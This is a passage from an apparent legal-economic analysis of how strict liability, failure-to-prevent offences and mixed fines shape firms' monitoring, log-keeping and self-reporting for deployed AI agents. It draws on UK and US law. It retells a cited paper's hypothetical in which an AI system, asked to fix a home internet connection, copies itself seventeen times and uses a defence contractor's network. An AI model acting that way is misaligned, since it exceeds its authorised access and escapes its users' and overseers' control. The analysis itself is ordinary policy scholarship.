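Arlen and Kraakman give another example in which this happens. Monitoring cuts the number of wrongs from five to two but raises the chance of detecting each one only to one in three, so the firm expects to pay two-thirds of a fine instead of a whole one. With a fine of £500,000, monitoring saves the firm about £167,000, so it will buy monitoring that costs £150,000. But it will still buy too little, because it would refuse to pay £200,000 for monitoring even though preventing three wrongs is worth £300,000 to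 society.

A fine of £900,000 would make the firm's saving equal to society's. But the firm would then expect to pay £300,000 for each wrong that did £100,000 of harm, so it would overspend on prevention and avoid some worthwhile uses of the agent. A court would also need to know how well monitoring works in order to set the fine, so strict liability would lose much of the advantage of being simple.

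The objection is also weak when victims discover the wrong themselves, since monitoring can then add little to the chance of detection. An investor who receives a false promise from an AI agent has it in writing and can compare it with the product's terms. Other wrongs are much harder for customers to notice. If an agent offers worse prices to customers from one ethnic group, each of them sees only their own price, and the pattern may appear only in the firm's logs.

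Monitoring may prevent more wrongs by AI agents than by human employees. A manager who catches one dishonest broker still has to watch the others, but engineers who find a fault in an AI agent may be able to correct every copy at once. If monitoring cut the wrongs in the main example from five to one, the firm would pay £400,000 in total, compared with £500,000 without monitoring. Monitoring would then save the firm money even though it makes detection more likely.

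Complete logs might also raise the chance of detection much more than tapes do. Faults in an AI agent tend to recur, so an investigator who finds one false promise can search every other conversation for the same words. If keeping logs made detection certain, even a single remaining wrong would bring the firm's total cost to £650,000, more than it would pay with no oversight.

The timing of review is likely to make a large difference. A firm that reviews messages from the first day may correct a fault after a handful of conversations, when there is little for anyone to sue over, while one that starts after a year may discover thousands of false statements for which it must pay. Strict liability therefore gives firms a good reason to test an agent thoroughly before release and watch it closely at the start, but also a reason to avoid reviewing old logs.

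A firm could also check its agent's messages as they go out and delete the records soon afterwards. The checks would be real oversight, because they would let the firm correct the agent and protect future customers. But deleting the records would make it harder for customers who had already lost money to prove their claims.

Judges can give firms less reason to delete logs. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that missing evidence is not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logging. Suppose courts presumed against firms that kept no logs, so that half of all wrongs led to a fine even without monitoring. The firm in the example would then expect to pay £1.25 million without monitoring and £900,000 with it. The presumption would help only if somebody suspected a wrong and brought a case, so it would do little about the discriminatory prices.

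Krawiec's *Organizational Misconduct* (2005) defends strict liability against Arlen's objection. She argues that courts know too little about internal compliance systems to judge whether they work, so a rule that gives credit for such systems encourages cheap, cosmetic ones. Employees can tell which systems are cosmetic, so the credibility problem returns. She thinks the problem with monitoring is easier to solve. The law could bar claimants and prosecutors from using what a firm learns through its own monitoring, and reduce the penalty for firms that cooperate after finding misconduct.

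Legal protection for the firm's records would solve the problem in the numerical example. If monitoring still reduced the wrongs to three but left the chance of detection at one in five, the firm's total cost would be £450,000, the same as with the filter. Secrecy may also weaken deterrence less for AI agents than for people. Brokers behave better if they expect the firm to report them, but engineers can improve an AI agent by correcting it, even if no one outside the firm finds out.

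But the secrecy would leave four out of five victims unaware that the agent had misled them, or unable to prove it, even though the firm had the proof on its servers. American states have given firms a similar privilege for environmental audits, and Arlen and Kraakman concluded that it did not create proper incentives to monitor, investigate and report. Lower penalties for firms that cooperate would leave the evidence available, but they would also turn strict liability into a form of mixed liability.

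### Firms that cannot pay

Strict liability works only if the firm has enough money to pay. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if its assets would not cover the harm it might cause, and as Shavell argued, such a firm will ignore any liability beyond its assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this problem among companies that sell legal help from AI systems. Many are young and have limited funds, but they can serve thousands of users at low cost, so a systematic error could cause losses far greater than their assets. Many also limit their liability in their terms of service.

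In the investor example from the beginning, strict liability cost the firm £500,000 a year without monitoring and £300,000 with it, so a firm with £1 million would monitor. A firm with only £250,000 goes bankrupt either way, so it has no financial reason to monitor.

The poorer firm would behave differently if it could escape liability by taking proper care, because it could then spend £100,000 on monitoring and keep the other £150,000. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge in a note that liability based on a duty of care may work better than strict liability where firms risk insolvency.

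Large companies can create the same problem deliberately. Shareholders generally lose only what they have invested in a company, and this protection also covers a parent company. A bank or retailer could put its riskiest AI agents in a subsidiary with very little capital, collect the profits in good years, and let the subsidiary fail after a disaster.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new kind of company that AI systems would run and humans would own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name. Each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate linking the action to the A-corp and, through it, to the human owners.

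The proposal responds to the difficulty of tracing responsibility. In the paper's opening story, a user asks an AI system to improve a home internet connection. The system makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one made the decision. Strict liability is of little use if the victim cannot tell which company's agent did the damage. Compulsory certificates would help identify the company even if the deployer kept no logs of its own, so a firm would gain less by not keeping logs.

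Arbel and colleagues also want liability to influence the AI systems directly. They argue that owners cannot watch every decision an agent makes, just as Walmart cannot foresee every crime an employee might commit. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve its goals. Paying damages would leave the A-corp with less of both, so the systems running it would have a reason to take precautions. Badly run A-corps would eventually go out of business.

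A-corps would be a useful addition if the agents respond to losses as the theory predicts, but they do not replace a solvent deployer. An A-corp with £10,000 can lose only £10,000, however many investors it misleads. Its owners would be responsible when they could reasonably have averted the harm, which is closer to a duty of care than to strict liability. A company could therefore reduce its own exposure by moving its investor agent into an A-corp, unless the A-corp had to hold enough money or insurance to cover likely claims. Bankruptcy would remove bad A-corps only after the damage, and their owners might start new ones. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that governments should ban businesses run by algorithms because such businesses would be useful mostly for crime.

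Compulsory insurance is a more familiar answer to insolvency. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that a premium turns a possible future disaster into a regular cost the firm pays now. The insurance has to be compulsory because a firm that could never pay its victims has no reason to insure against their claims. Studies of environmental harm found strong evidence that judgment-proof firms behave differently and that requiring insurance can improve results. The law could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of their own money. That may be better if insurers cannot see how carefully a firm supervises its agents, because they would have to charge careful and careless firms the same.

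A market for this insurance is developing. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a policy from Armilla with cover of up to $25 million and an audit-linked policy from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company with cover of $50 million. Insurers are also starting to exclude AI from directors' and officers' policies. *Operational Agency* (2026) expects AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, with premiums coming to depend on specific safety controls. Insurers could then do some of the checking that strict liability spares the courts, though they too could mistake a firm's well-written policy for a working control.

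Insurance also does not remove the disincentive to monitor. Suppose an insurer covers the firm in the main example and pays £100,000 for each wrong that comes to light. It expects one claim a year if the firm does not monitor and 1.5 if it does, so an accurate premium would be higher with monitoring. The insurer would have good reason to insist on filters and tests before release, but less reason to check whether the firm reads its logs.

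## Failure-to-prevent offences with a due-diligence defence

Under strict liability, a firm that monitors its AI agents can pay more than one that ignores them, because monitoring uncovers wrongs that would otherwise stay hidden. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, the firm avoids the penalty altogether if it proves it had good procedures to stop the wrong.

The UK first used this design for corporate crime in section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010. To convict a company under a 2009 draft, prosecutors would have had to identify a "responsible person" and prove that this person had been negligent in failing to prevent the bribe, according to Korotana's *The Corporate 'Failure to Prevent' Principle in the UK Bribery Act 2010* (2024). Parliament dropped that requirement and left the company to show that its procedures were good enough. Lord Saville, who chaired a later parliamentary review of the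 Act, said approvingly that it "puts the onus on companies" to behave ethically (Hansard, *Grand Committee*, 2021).

### What each side has to prove

The fraud offence in section 199 of the 2023 Act requires an underlying crime, such as fraud by false representation, false accounting or fraudulent trading, or helping someone else to commit one of these. Prosecutors do not have to charge the individual who committed it. But unless a court has already convicted that person, prosecutors must prove the person's crime beyond reasonable doubt at the company's trial, including what the person knew or intended.

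The offender must also be an associated person. Employees, agents and subsidiaries qualify, and so does anyone else while performing services for or on behalf of the company, with or without a contract. The Home Office says this does not cover services provided *to* the company, such as those of its outside lawyers and accountants. On this reasoning, a developer that only licenses a model to a bank is probably not associated with the bank, but a contractor that uses AI agents to sell the bank's products probably is. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit the underlying crime.

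For bribery and fraud, the associated person must have intended to benefit the company. The company need not gain anything, and the benefit need not be the main motive. In the Home Office's example, a company may be guilty when a salesperson misleads customers to earn more commission, because the commission depends on the company's sales. The fraud offence also covers frauds meant to benefit the company's clients, unless the company was itself a victim. A company is not guilty when an employee steals from it, whereas under the senior manager test it could be guilty of a fraud against itself.

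The company has to prove its defence on the balance of probabilities. Its fraud-prevention procedures must have been in place when the fraud happened, so later improvements do not count. A company that fails to prove the defence faces a fine. Its directors do not commit the offence by failing to stop the fraud, but prosecutors can still charge whoever carried it out.

### Three British statutes

Parliament extended the design to tax evasion in sections 45 and 46 of the Criminal Finances Act 2017, and then to fraud in 2023.

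| | Bribery Act 2010, section 7 | Criminal Finances Act 2017, sections 45 and 46 | 2023 Act, section 199 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying crime | Bribing a person or a foreign official | Helping someone evade UK tax (45) or foreign tax (46) | A listed fraud offence |
| Intended benefit | Business or a business advantage for the company | None needed | A direct or indirect benefit to the company or its clients |
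| Size of company | Any | Any | Large only |
| Link with the UK | The company is British or does some business in the UK | UK tax (45); a British company, some UK business or some UK conduct (46) | Part of the fraud, or the gain or loss, is in the UK |
| Defence | "Adequate" procedures | "Reasonable" procedures, or it was reasonable to have none | Same as for tax evasion |

The bribery offence can apply even when the bribery happens entirely overseas, as Slaughter and May's *Countdown to Compliance* (2024) points out. A British manufacturer therefore has to consider what its sales agents do in every country where they work. The fraud offence covers only frauds with a connection to the UK.

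The tax offences involve a taxpayer who evades tax, an associated person who knowingly helps, and a company that fails to prevent the help. Nobody has to intend to benefit the company, so a bank could be guilty if an adviser, while acting as its employee, helped a client evade tax in return for a private payment.

Only the fraud offence has a size threshold, which is based on staff, turnover and assets, not on how many AI agents a company runs. A company with 40 employees and agents talking to a million customers could fall outside the offence if either its turnover or its assets did not exceed the limit. A large group cannot escape liability just by putting its agents in a small subsidiary, because the subsidiary can be guilty if one of its employees commits fraud for the subsidiary's benefit. Ministers can change or abolish the threshold by regulation.

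Companies have worried about the word "adequate" in the Bribery Act, because a prosecutor could argue that any procedures that failed to stop a bribe were inadequate. In its 2011 guidance, *The Bribery Act 2010*, the Ministry of Justice accepts that no procedures can prevent all bribery. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2019 thought judges were very unlikely to read the word so strictly. It still recommended stating in the guidance that "adequate" means nothing more stringent than "reasonable in all the circumstances", according to Fieldfisher's *House of Lords Select Committee determines Bribery Act 2010 is an exemplary piece of legislation*.

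O'Sullivan (2025), in *An Analysis and Critique of the Failure to Prevent Model*, is less confident. He argues that courts have judged procedures by their results after the offence, and that the jury in the first contested bribery case was not directed to consider the surrounding circumstances. Most of his evidence, though, comes from settlements, where no jury considered the defence. If he is right, the defence would be nearly worthless, since a court only considers it after the procedures have failed. The offence would then have the same effect on monitoring as strict liability.

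Australia adopted the model in 2024 with an offence of failing to prevent the bribery of foreign officials. Its government chose the older wording, "adequate procedures", and published guidance on such procedures.

### Six principles for a firm with AI agents

The bribery guidance set out six principles. The tax evasion guidance mirrors them, as the Fraud Advisory Panel's *Criminal Finances Act 2017* (2020) explains, and the fraud guidance is similar, according to Lewis Silkin's *New failure to prevent fraud guidance published* (2024). The Home Office mentions AI only in passing in the fraud guidance, once as a possible source of new opportunities for fraud and once as a tool for detecting it. A firm therefore has to work out for itself what the principles mean for its agents. *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026), an article by the law firm WilmerHale, offers some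 suggestions.

For top-level commitment, the Home Office expects boards to reject profit that depends on fraud, set aside a budget for prevention and give the head of compliance direct access to the board or chief executive. A board might have to accept lower sales after engineers stop its AI sales agent from exaggerating. WilmerHale recommends making a senior manager accountable for each higher-risk use of AI. Doing so supports the firm's due-diligence defence, but the senior manager test discourages it. An English company is subject to both rules, so its lawyers may disagree about which matters more.

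**Risk assessment.** Firms should assess the opportunities and motives for fraud, and how people might excuse it. With an AI agent, the opportunity might be that it can write to customers without review, the motive might be a manager's sales target, and the excuse might be that the system wrote the message. According to the Home Office, firms typically repeat the assessment every two years, and a court may reject the defence if the assessment is out of date. An AI agent's developer may replace the underlying model several times in that period. WilmerHale advises firms to review the risk whenever they make a material change to the model or its use.

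A firm's prevention procedures should be proportionate to the risk and to how much control the firm has. The Home Office expects a firm to have more control over its employees than over outsourced workers. A firm has even more control over an AI agent, because it can choose which data the agent uses and block the agent's messages before they go out, so a court might reasonably expect more of it. The firm should also have people who did not write its prevention plan test it. If the firm decides not to act on a risk, it should record that decision and the name and position of whoever made it.

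**Due diligence** normally means checking the people and businesses that act for the firm. A firm that buys an AI agent should also check the supplier and the system, and WilmerHale recommends contracts that let the firm audit the output. The Home Office warns that checks designed for a different risk may not be enough. For example, a security review might show that nobody can break into the agent but not whether it misleads customers.

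**Communication** covers training and whistleblowing. The people who set an agent's goals or approve its messages need training most, because their choices could turn a false message into fraud. The Home Office points out that a ban on fraud from senior managers is not enough if middle managers encourage staff to ignore it. A firm can at least put the ban directly into the agent's instructions, which was the most effective way to reduce cheating in experiments by Köbis and colleagues.

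For monitoring and review, the firm should try to detect fraud, investigate what it finds and check that its preventive measures work. For an AI agent, this could include sampling its messages. WilmerHale also suggests treating AI errors as a separate kind of incident, with clear rules for telling the legal team. Some of the Home Office's own examples are weaker, such as collecting data on how many staff have attended fraud training, from which a firm would learn almost nothing about what an agent is telling customers.

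### A finance director and an AI-drafted announcement

WilmerHale illustrates the fraud offence with a listed company that uses an AI system to draft its half-year results announcement from earlier announcements, management guidance and internal data. The draft presents a significant project as a profitable contract and includes an estimate of the profit. The finance director knows that the contract is unsigned, although it is very likely to go ahead. The director approves the announcement without qualification to raise the share price, and assumes that the company could blame the system if anyone questioned the statement. The negotiations then fail, the company publishes a correction and the SFO investigates.

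The design handles this case easily because a person may have been dishonest. The director is an associated person because they are an employee, and they meant to benefit the company. The crime would be fraud by false representation. To decide whether the director was dishonest, a court would ask how ordinary decent people would regard the conduct, given what the director knew. The director could argue that the announcement reflected a genuine expectation. It hardly matters that software wrote the sentence, because the company published it as its own.

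If prosecutors prove the fraud, the company has to defend its procedures. WilmerHale expects the SFO to ask whether the company had identified AI as a fraud risk in its public statements, who approved those statements and what checks the approvers had to make. A rule that someone must compare every claim about a contract with the signed document would probably have stopped this announcement, or at least forced the director to break the rule openly.

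The company's training could support its defence, but it could also make the underlying fraud easier to prove, since a director who has learned that AI systems make mistakes cannot easily claim to have trusted one. WilmerHale thinks that approving an AI-written statement without checking it may be evidence of dishonesty if the employee knew the risk. A jury might instead see laziness, and prosecutors would have to prove dishonesty beyond reasonable doubt.

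A finance director is almost certainly a senior manager, so the company could be guilty under the senior manager test however good its procedures were. The failure-to-prevent offence would matter more if a junior employee in investor relations had approved the announcement. If the system had published it without anyone reading it, there might be no dishonest person.

### Why a careful firm gains by monitoring

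The main advantage of this design is that a large firm cannot avoid liability by keeping its leaders ignorant. Under the senior manager test, a firm benefits if reports about an AI agent go only to junior staff. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, a junior employee's fraud can make the firm liable, and a firm whose managers never saw the reports will find it harder to prove that its procedures were reasonable.

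With a full defence, a firm that monitors its agent pays no fines for the wrongs that come to light. In the main example of strict liability, monitoring cut the number of wrongs from five to three but raised the share that came to light from a fifth to a half, so the firm's total cost rose from £500,000 to £900,000. With the defence, its only cost is the £150,000 it spends on monitoring.

In England the defence protects the firm only from prosecution, and victims can still claim compensation. The last row below covers the case where the firm also pays £100,000 for each wrong that is discovered.

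| Rule | No oversight | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | £500,000 | £900,000 |
| Full defence for a firm that monitors | £500,000 | £150,000 |
| Full defence, with compensation for victims | £600,000 | £300,000 |

Monitoring is still the cheapest choice when the firm has to compensate victims. It raises the compensation from £100,000 to £150,000 but saves the firm far more in fines.

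Like a duty of care, the defence gives firms that could not afford the fine a reason to monitor their AI agents. Small companies can use it against charges of failing to prevent bribery or the facilitation of tax evasion, but the fraud offence does not apply to most of them.

The burden of proof also affects whether a firm keeps its logs. Under strict liability, a firm benefits when evidence disappears, but here it needs evidence to prove its due diligence. WilmerHale notes that these cases often depend on what a company can prove afterwards, and recommends keeping the instructions given to the AI system, its drafts and the record of who approved them. The same documents could help prosecutors prove the underlying fraud, which they must do before the firm needs a defence. A firm that doubts its procedures may therefore still be tempted to delete its logs, though one that trusts them will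 probably keep them.

The defence gives a firm much less reason to report what it finds. The statutes define prevention procedures as those designed to stop associated persons from committing the crime, and the defence does not require the firm to tell the victim or the authorities afterwards. Suppose the firm in the example finds a false statement that anyone else has a one in two chance of discovering. Even with a defence that is certain to succeed, it expects to pay £50,000 in compensation if it keeps quiet and £100,000 if it tells the investor. A firm with an uncertain defence has more to lose by reporting, because prosecutors could then bring a case that it may not be able to answer. Prosecutors consider disclosure when deciding whether to prosecute or offer a DPA, but any reward is at their discretion.

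### The harm that remains

In the example, three wrongs still occur despite monitoring, causing £300,000 of harm. With a full defence and no compensation, the firm pays for none of this harm, so it will use the agent whenever the agent earns more than the £150,000 that monitoring costs. Society as a whole benefits only if the agent earns more than £450,000. An agent that earned £400,000 would make the firm a profit of £250,000 but leave society £50,000 worse off.

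Compensation narrows this gap but does not close it, because half of the victims never find out what happened. If the firm also pays the victims who do find out, it will use the agent only if the agent earns more than £300,000. A court could in theory decide that a careful firm would have used the agent for fewer customers, but it would have to judge a commercial decision that the firm knows much more about.

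Whether letting careful firms off is a serious defect depends on the purpose of criminal law. It is a defect if the purpose is to make firms pay the full cost of their activities. But if a careful employer deserves no punishment, as Lord Diplock argued in the *Tesco* case, the defence is the best feature of the design. Civil liability can then deal with the remaining cost, at least where victims know they have a claim.

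O'Sullivan instead objects that a company that ignored bribery for years commits the same offence as one that missed a single suspicious payment, so the conviction does not show how blameworthy each company was. Judges can still impose very different fines, and firms base their calculations on the size of the fine, so this problem matters more for the law's moral message than for oversight.

### Judging procedures and keeping records

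Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide how much care is enough. With a due-diligence defence it does, and its mistakes affect what firms do. If a court rejects the defence of the monitoring firm in the example, the firm's total cost is £900,000 again. Monitoring is cheaper than doing nothing only if the firm expects courts to accept the defence more than about 53% of the time.

Wrongly accepting ineffective compliance matters just as much as wrongly rejecting real monitoring. If courts accept real monitoring nine times out of ten, it costs the firm £225,000 on average. Suppose a set of policies and training certificates costs £10,000 and prevents nothing. It would be cheaper overall if courts accepted it more than 57% of the time. The design therefore needs courts that can usually, though not always, tell real monitoring from ineffective compliance.

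Supporters can reply that judges assess reasonable care in many other fields, such as medical negligence, with the help of expert witnesses. The company also knows its own procedures best, so it makes sense to require it to prove that they were reasonable. This argument is stronger for familiar controls, such as checks on payments, than for AI agents, because there is less agreement about how a careful firm oversees them.

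A vague standard can also make firms produce too many documents. A firm can follow the fraud guidance and still have no defence, or depart from it and still have one. Slaughter and May advises that firms will need to explain, with evidence, why they did not adopt a specific recommendation. A firm that falls slightly short of the defence commits the same offence as one that did nothing, even if the judge sets a lower fine. A cautious compliance officer will therefore adopt every recommendation, useful or not, and write a memo about each. O'Sullivan quotes Kenneth Hayne, who led an Australian banking inquiry, warning that complicated law encourages people to tick boxes instead of asking "What is the right thing to do?"

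Some of this paperwork is useful. A manager who has to sign a decision to let an AI agent write to customers without review will find it harder to claim later that nobody had thought about the risk. Such a record helps if it makes the manager reconsider. A 60-page AI policy that the agent's engineers have never opened may help the company's lawyers, but it helps no one else.

Korotana accepts that critics have called the bribery offence vague, but argues that its purpose of discouraging a culture of bribery is clear enough and that courts can settle its limits. Courts would need a steady supply of contested cases to do that. Trade bodies could produce more detailed standards sooner. Under the 2017 Act, the Chancellor can formally approve guidance that others have written about preventing tax evasion. The 2023 Act has no equivalent for fraud, so any detailed standards the banking industry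 wrote for AI sales agents would be only advisory.

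## Strict liability with reductions for monitoring and reporting

Under strict liability, a firm can pay more if it monitors its AI agents, while a due-diligence defence lets it ignore any harm that its monitoring fails to prevent. To avoid both problems, Arlen and Kraakman prefer a form of mixed liability with two fines, a lower one for firms that monitor, investigate and report, and a higher one for the rest.

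### A lower fine and a higher one

The lower fine equals the harm divided by the chance of detecting a wrong when the firm monitors properly and reports what it finds. The higher fine equals the harm divided by the smaller chance of detection without the firm's help. In the main example, each wrong causes £100,000 of harm. Monitoring costs £150,000, cuts the number of wrongs from five to three and raises the chance of detecting each one from one in five to one in two. The lower fine is therefore £200,000 and the higher fine £500,000.

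| The firm's choice | Wrongs that come to light, on average | Fine for each | Expected fines | Firm's total cost | Harm plus cost of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 1 | £500,000 | £500,000 | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| Monitoring and reporting | 1.5 | £200,000 | £300,000 | £450,000 | £450,000 |

The firm's cost now equals society's in both rows, so the firm saves £50,000 by monitoring.

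The lower fine also gives a careful firm a reason to do more than monitor. Each further wrong it prevents saves it £100,000 on average, so it would pay £80,000 for a filter that stopped one more. It would use the agent only if the agent earned more than £450,000, which is also when society gains from its use. The firm would therefore switch off the agent earning £400,000 that it kept running under a full defence.

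If the firm finds a false statement that has a 50% chance of coming to light anyway, it expects to pay £250,000 if it keeps quiet and £200,000 if it reports, so it reports. If the chance were below 40%, keeping quiet would be cheaper. For a wrong with only a 20% chance of discovery, such as price discrimination that individual customers cannot see, the higher fine would have to be £1 million. Arlen and Kraakman therefore set the higher fine at the amount that makes monitoring worthwhile beforehand or the amount that makes reporting worthwhile afterwards, whichever is greater.

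Under a scheme with only two fines, a compliance director who expects the sales department to hide bad news may decide that the firm will never qualify for the lower fine, and so stop spending on monitoring too. Where this is a risk, Arlen and Kraakman prefer intermediate fines, one for a firm that monitored but concealed wrongdoing and another for a firm that reported wrongdoing but had not monitored.

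### What a court would have to judge

To set these fines, a court has to estimate how likely a wrong was to be discovered. This is difficult because judges see only the wrongs that were discovered, and hindsight makes discovery look more likely than it was. The court must also decide whether the firm monitored enough. Arlen and Kraakman point out that it can do this by asking only whether some further measure would have prevented more harm than it cost, without having to design the ideal programme.

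If a court mistakes paperwork for monitoring, paperwork can be the cheaper choice for the firm. Suppose the firm spends £10,000 on policies and training certificates that prevent nothing and leave the chance of detection at one in five. If the court accepts them as monitoring, the firm expects to pay one fine of £200,000, or £210,000 in total, which is less than half the cost of real monitoring. In the first comparison of the four designs, monitoring was cheapest even when the court made this mistake, but only because every wrong was detected.

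If courts recognise real monitoring nine times out of ten, monitoring costs the firm £495,000 on average. Paperwork is cheaper if courts accept it as real monitoring more than 5% of the time, compared with 57% under a failure-to-prevent offence, so on these numbers mixed liability is far easier to cheat. Raising the higher fine to £1 million increases the threshold to 55%, so a fine that looks excessive may be necessary to protect the scheme from judges' mistakes. But the larger fine may also lead careful firms to monitor too much, for fear that a court will misjudge them.

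Another option is to ignore the firm's programme and divide the harm by the actual chance of detection at that firm. A firm with only paperwork would then owe £500,000 for each detected wrong, because its paperwork did nothing to expose wrongs. Arlen and Kraakman see the appeal of this simpler rule but doubt that it would work well for employees, because it does not solve the credibility problem. A firm can still save money by threatening to review its brokers' calls and then not doing so.

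This objection is weaker for AI agents because a firm cannot stop their false statements just by announcing a review. Somebody has to read the messages and fix the fault. The simpler rule might therefore suit AI agents better than it suits brokers, though it still gives a firm little reason to report a wrong it has already found.

### The American sentencing guidelines

The US Sentencing Commission's guidelines for organisations, the best-known attempt at mixed liability, have been advisory since 2005. A judge starts with a base fine, usually the largest of the firm's gain, the loss it caused deliberately or recklessly, and an amount set for the type of offence. The judge then multiplies the base fine by a number that depends on the firm's "culpability score".

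Every firm starts with five points. It gets up to five more if senior people took part in the crime or tolerated it, and larger firms get the most. An effective compliance programme removes three points. Prompt reporting removes five, provided the firm also cooperates and accepts responsibility, which usually means pleading guilty. If the firm does not report but cooperates and accepts responsibility once caught, it loses two points. The table shows the fine for a firm without a compliance programme, as a multiple of the base fine.

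| Score before reductions | No reporting or cooperation | Cooperates only after being caught | Reports and cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 2 | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| 8 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 1.2 to 2.4 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 10 | 2 to 4 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 1 to 2 |

Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that these reductions are too small to make firms look for crimes or report them. A firm with more than 200 employees can expect a starting culpability score of at least eight for crimes such as securities fraud, because someone with authority is usually involved. With 5,000 employees, it would start at ten. If the larger firm discovers a fraud, it can report it and pay one to two times the base fine, or keep quiet and pay 1.6 to 3.2 times the base fine if caught. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of being caught is above about 63%, and Arlen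 thinks the government detects far less than a third of financial crimes.

Reporting can cut a small firm's fine by 90% or more if its managers were not involved. The rules therefore reward reporting least in large firms with guilty managers, where crimes are hardest to detect and can do the most harm.

Compliance programmes have the same problem. In one of Arlen's examples, a firm with 1,000 employees expects seven crimes, each with a one in ten chance of leading to a penalty. A programme would prevent three of them but raise the chance of a penalty for each of the other four to one in four. The guidelines would cut the fine by a third. The firm expects to pay 0.7 of a full fine without the programme and 0.67 with it, so it will adopt the programme only if it costs less than 3% of a fine.

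Arlen and Kraakman made a similar criticism in 1997. They argued that the reduction should depend on how much a firm's monitoring raises the chance of detection, whereas the Commission wanted similar crimes to receive similar fines. Arlen and Kraakman also thought the most favoured firms paid too little. A firm that earns every reduction may owe only 5% to 20% of the loss, plus compensation to victims, but in the main example it should pay twice the harm because only half of the wrongs come to light.

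The evidence on how firms responded is limited. Arlen cites her study with Cindy Alexander and Mark Cohen, which found that crimes at publicly traded companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before. If the guidelines had led firms to find and report crimes sooner, the crimes should have become shorter. According to the Sentencing Commission's data, an average of only one convicted firm a year had reported its own crime.

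Firms may report more often than that number suggests, because many that do avoid conviction and never appear in the data. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett also found that the Commission had missed many convictions, including some of firms that seem to have reported themselves. A study by Rebecca Files gives some idea of the risk of reporting. Among companies that corrected their published accounts, those that told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, were significantly more likely to face a penalty.

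### The Justice Department's offer

In 1999 Eric Holder, then deputy attorney general, told American prosecutors to consider a company's compliance and cooperation when deciding whether to charge it. Since then, prosecutors have often settled with cooperative companies instead of seeking convictions. Arlen thinks this gives firms a much stronger reason to report than the guidelines do.

The reward for self-reporting is now larger and more certain. On 10 March 2026 the US Department of Justice published its first corporate self-reporting policy for all criminal cases except competition cases. According to Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy all criminal cases*, a company that voluntarily reports a crime, cooperates fully and puts things right will face no charge, penalty or outside monitor unless there are aggravating circumstances, such as repeat offending or especially serious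 or widespread misconduct. Even then, prosecutors may decide not to charge.

A company that narrowly fails to qualify can still get a lower penalty, but the new policy made that reduction smaller (Mondaq, *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, 2026). For firms that do not qualify for these benefits, prosecutors decide the form and size of the settlement (Foley & Lardner, *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026). The policy replaced the separate rules of individual offices, which should make outcomes easier to predict (Debevoise & Plimpton, *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026).

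Prosecutors might prefer this policy to Arlen and Kraakman's scheme because it makes reporting worthwhile at a lower chance of being caught. In the main example, suppose that a firm that reports pays only £100,000 in compensation for each wrong, and that the penalty for silence is still £500,000. Reporting is then cheaper whenever the chance of being caught is above 20%, compared with 40% under Arlen and Kraakman's fines. However, a firm that monitors pays for only half of the remaining harm, as it does under a due-diligence defence when it also compensates victims.

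A company usually has to report before the authorities learn of the crime, so it has a reason to hurry. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) says that the policy's rules on whistleblowers make fast internal investigations more important. Arlen and Kraakman warned that rewarding only firms that report first may lead them to spend too much on monitoring to detect crimes before the government does, and that a careful firm may lose its reward because an investigator happened to be quicker. But the rule also stops a firm from getting full credit by pretending it found nothing.

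### Settlements in Britain

British law has no guaranteed exemption. A company that reports an economic crime may be able to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement. In 2025 the Serious Fraud Office issued guidance saying that a company that reports promptly and cooperates fully can expect an invitation to negotiate one, except in unusual cases. A judge still has to approve the agreement.

Under the Crime and Courts Act 2013, the penalty in a deferred prosecution agreement must be broadly comparable to the fine after a guilty plea, and an early plea usually earns a reduction of a third. A company that doesn't report but pleads guilty when caught can therefore get much the same reduction as one that reported. Judges have approved reductions of up to half for companies that cooperated exceptionally well. Even with a reduction of half, reporting lowers the expected fine only if the chance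 of being caught is above 75%.

For many companies the main benefit of a DPA is avoiding a conviction, which can disqualify them from public contracts. This matters a great deal to a defence contractor but less to a retailer whose AI agents sell only to consumers. A DPA still has an advantage over the American exemption, because the company pays a penalty on top of compensation and so bears more of the cost of the harm.

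### When a discount makes wrongdoing pay

In *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (2020), the legal scholar John Coffee argues that rewards have replaced penalties in American enforcement. A firm deciding whether to report has to consider both the discount for reporting and the penalty for silence, so a large discount does little if the penalty is small or unlikely.

Discounts on fines can also increase the harm that firms do. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, model a company that chooses how much harmful activity to carry out. Fines are too low to make the activity unprofitable, and the company pays its manager in shares to maximise profit. The company continues until the authorities detect the harm, with a 40% chance of detection in each period. It can adopt a compliance programme that raises this chance, and it gets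 10% off its fine for every five percentage points added, up to 40% off.

The programme shortens the misconduct, but the discount makes each period of misconduct more profitable, so the company does more harm while it lasts. The table shows the expected harm, in arbitrary units, for three levels of fine. In the last column, the law requires a programme with a 60% chance of detection and gives no discount for it.

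| Fine as a share of the profit from misconduct | No programme | Voluntary programme with discount | Compulsory programme, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 7.1 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| One-third | 13.1 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| One-sixth | 15.6 | 15.6 (company declines) | 11.2 |

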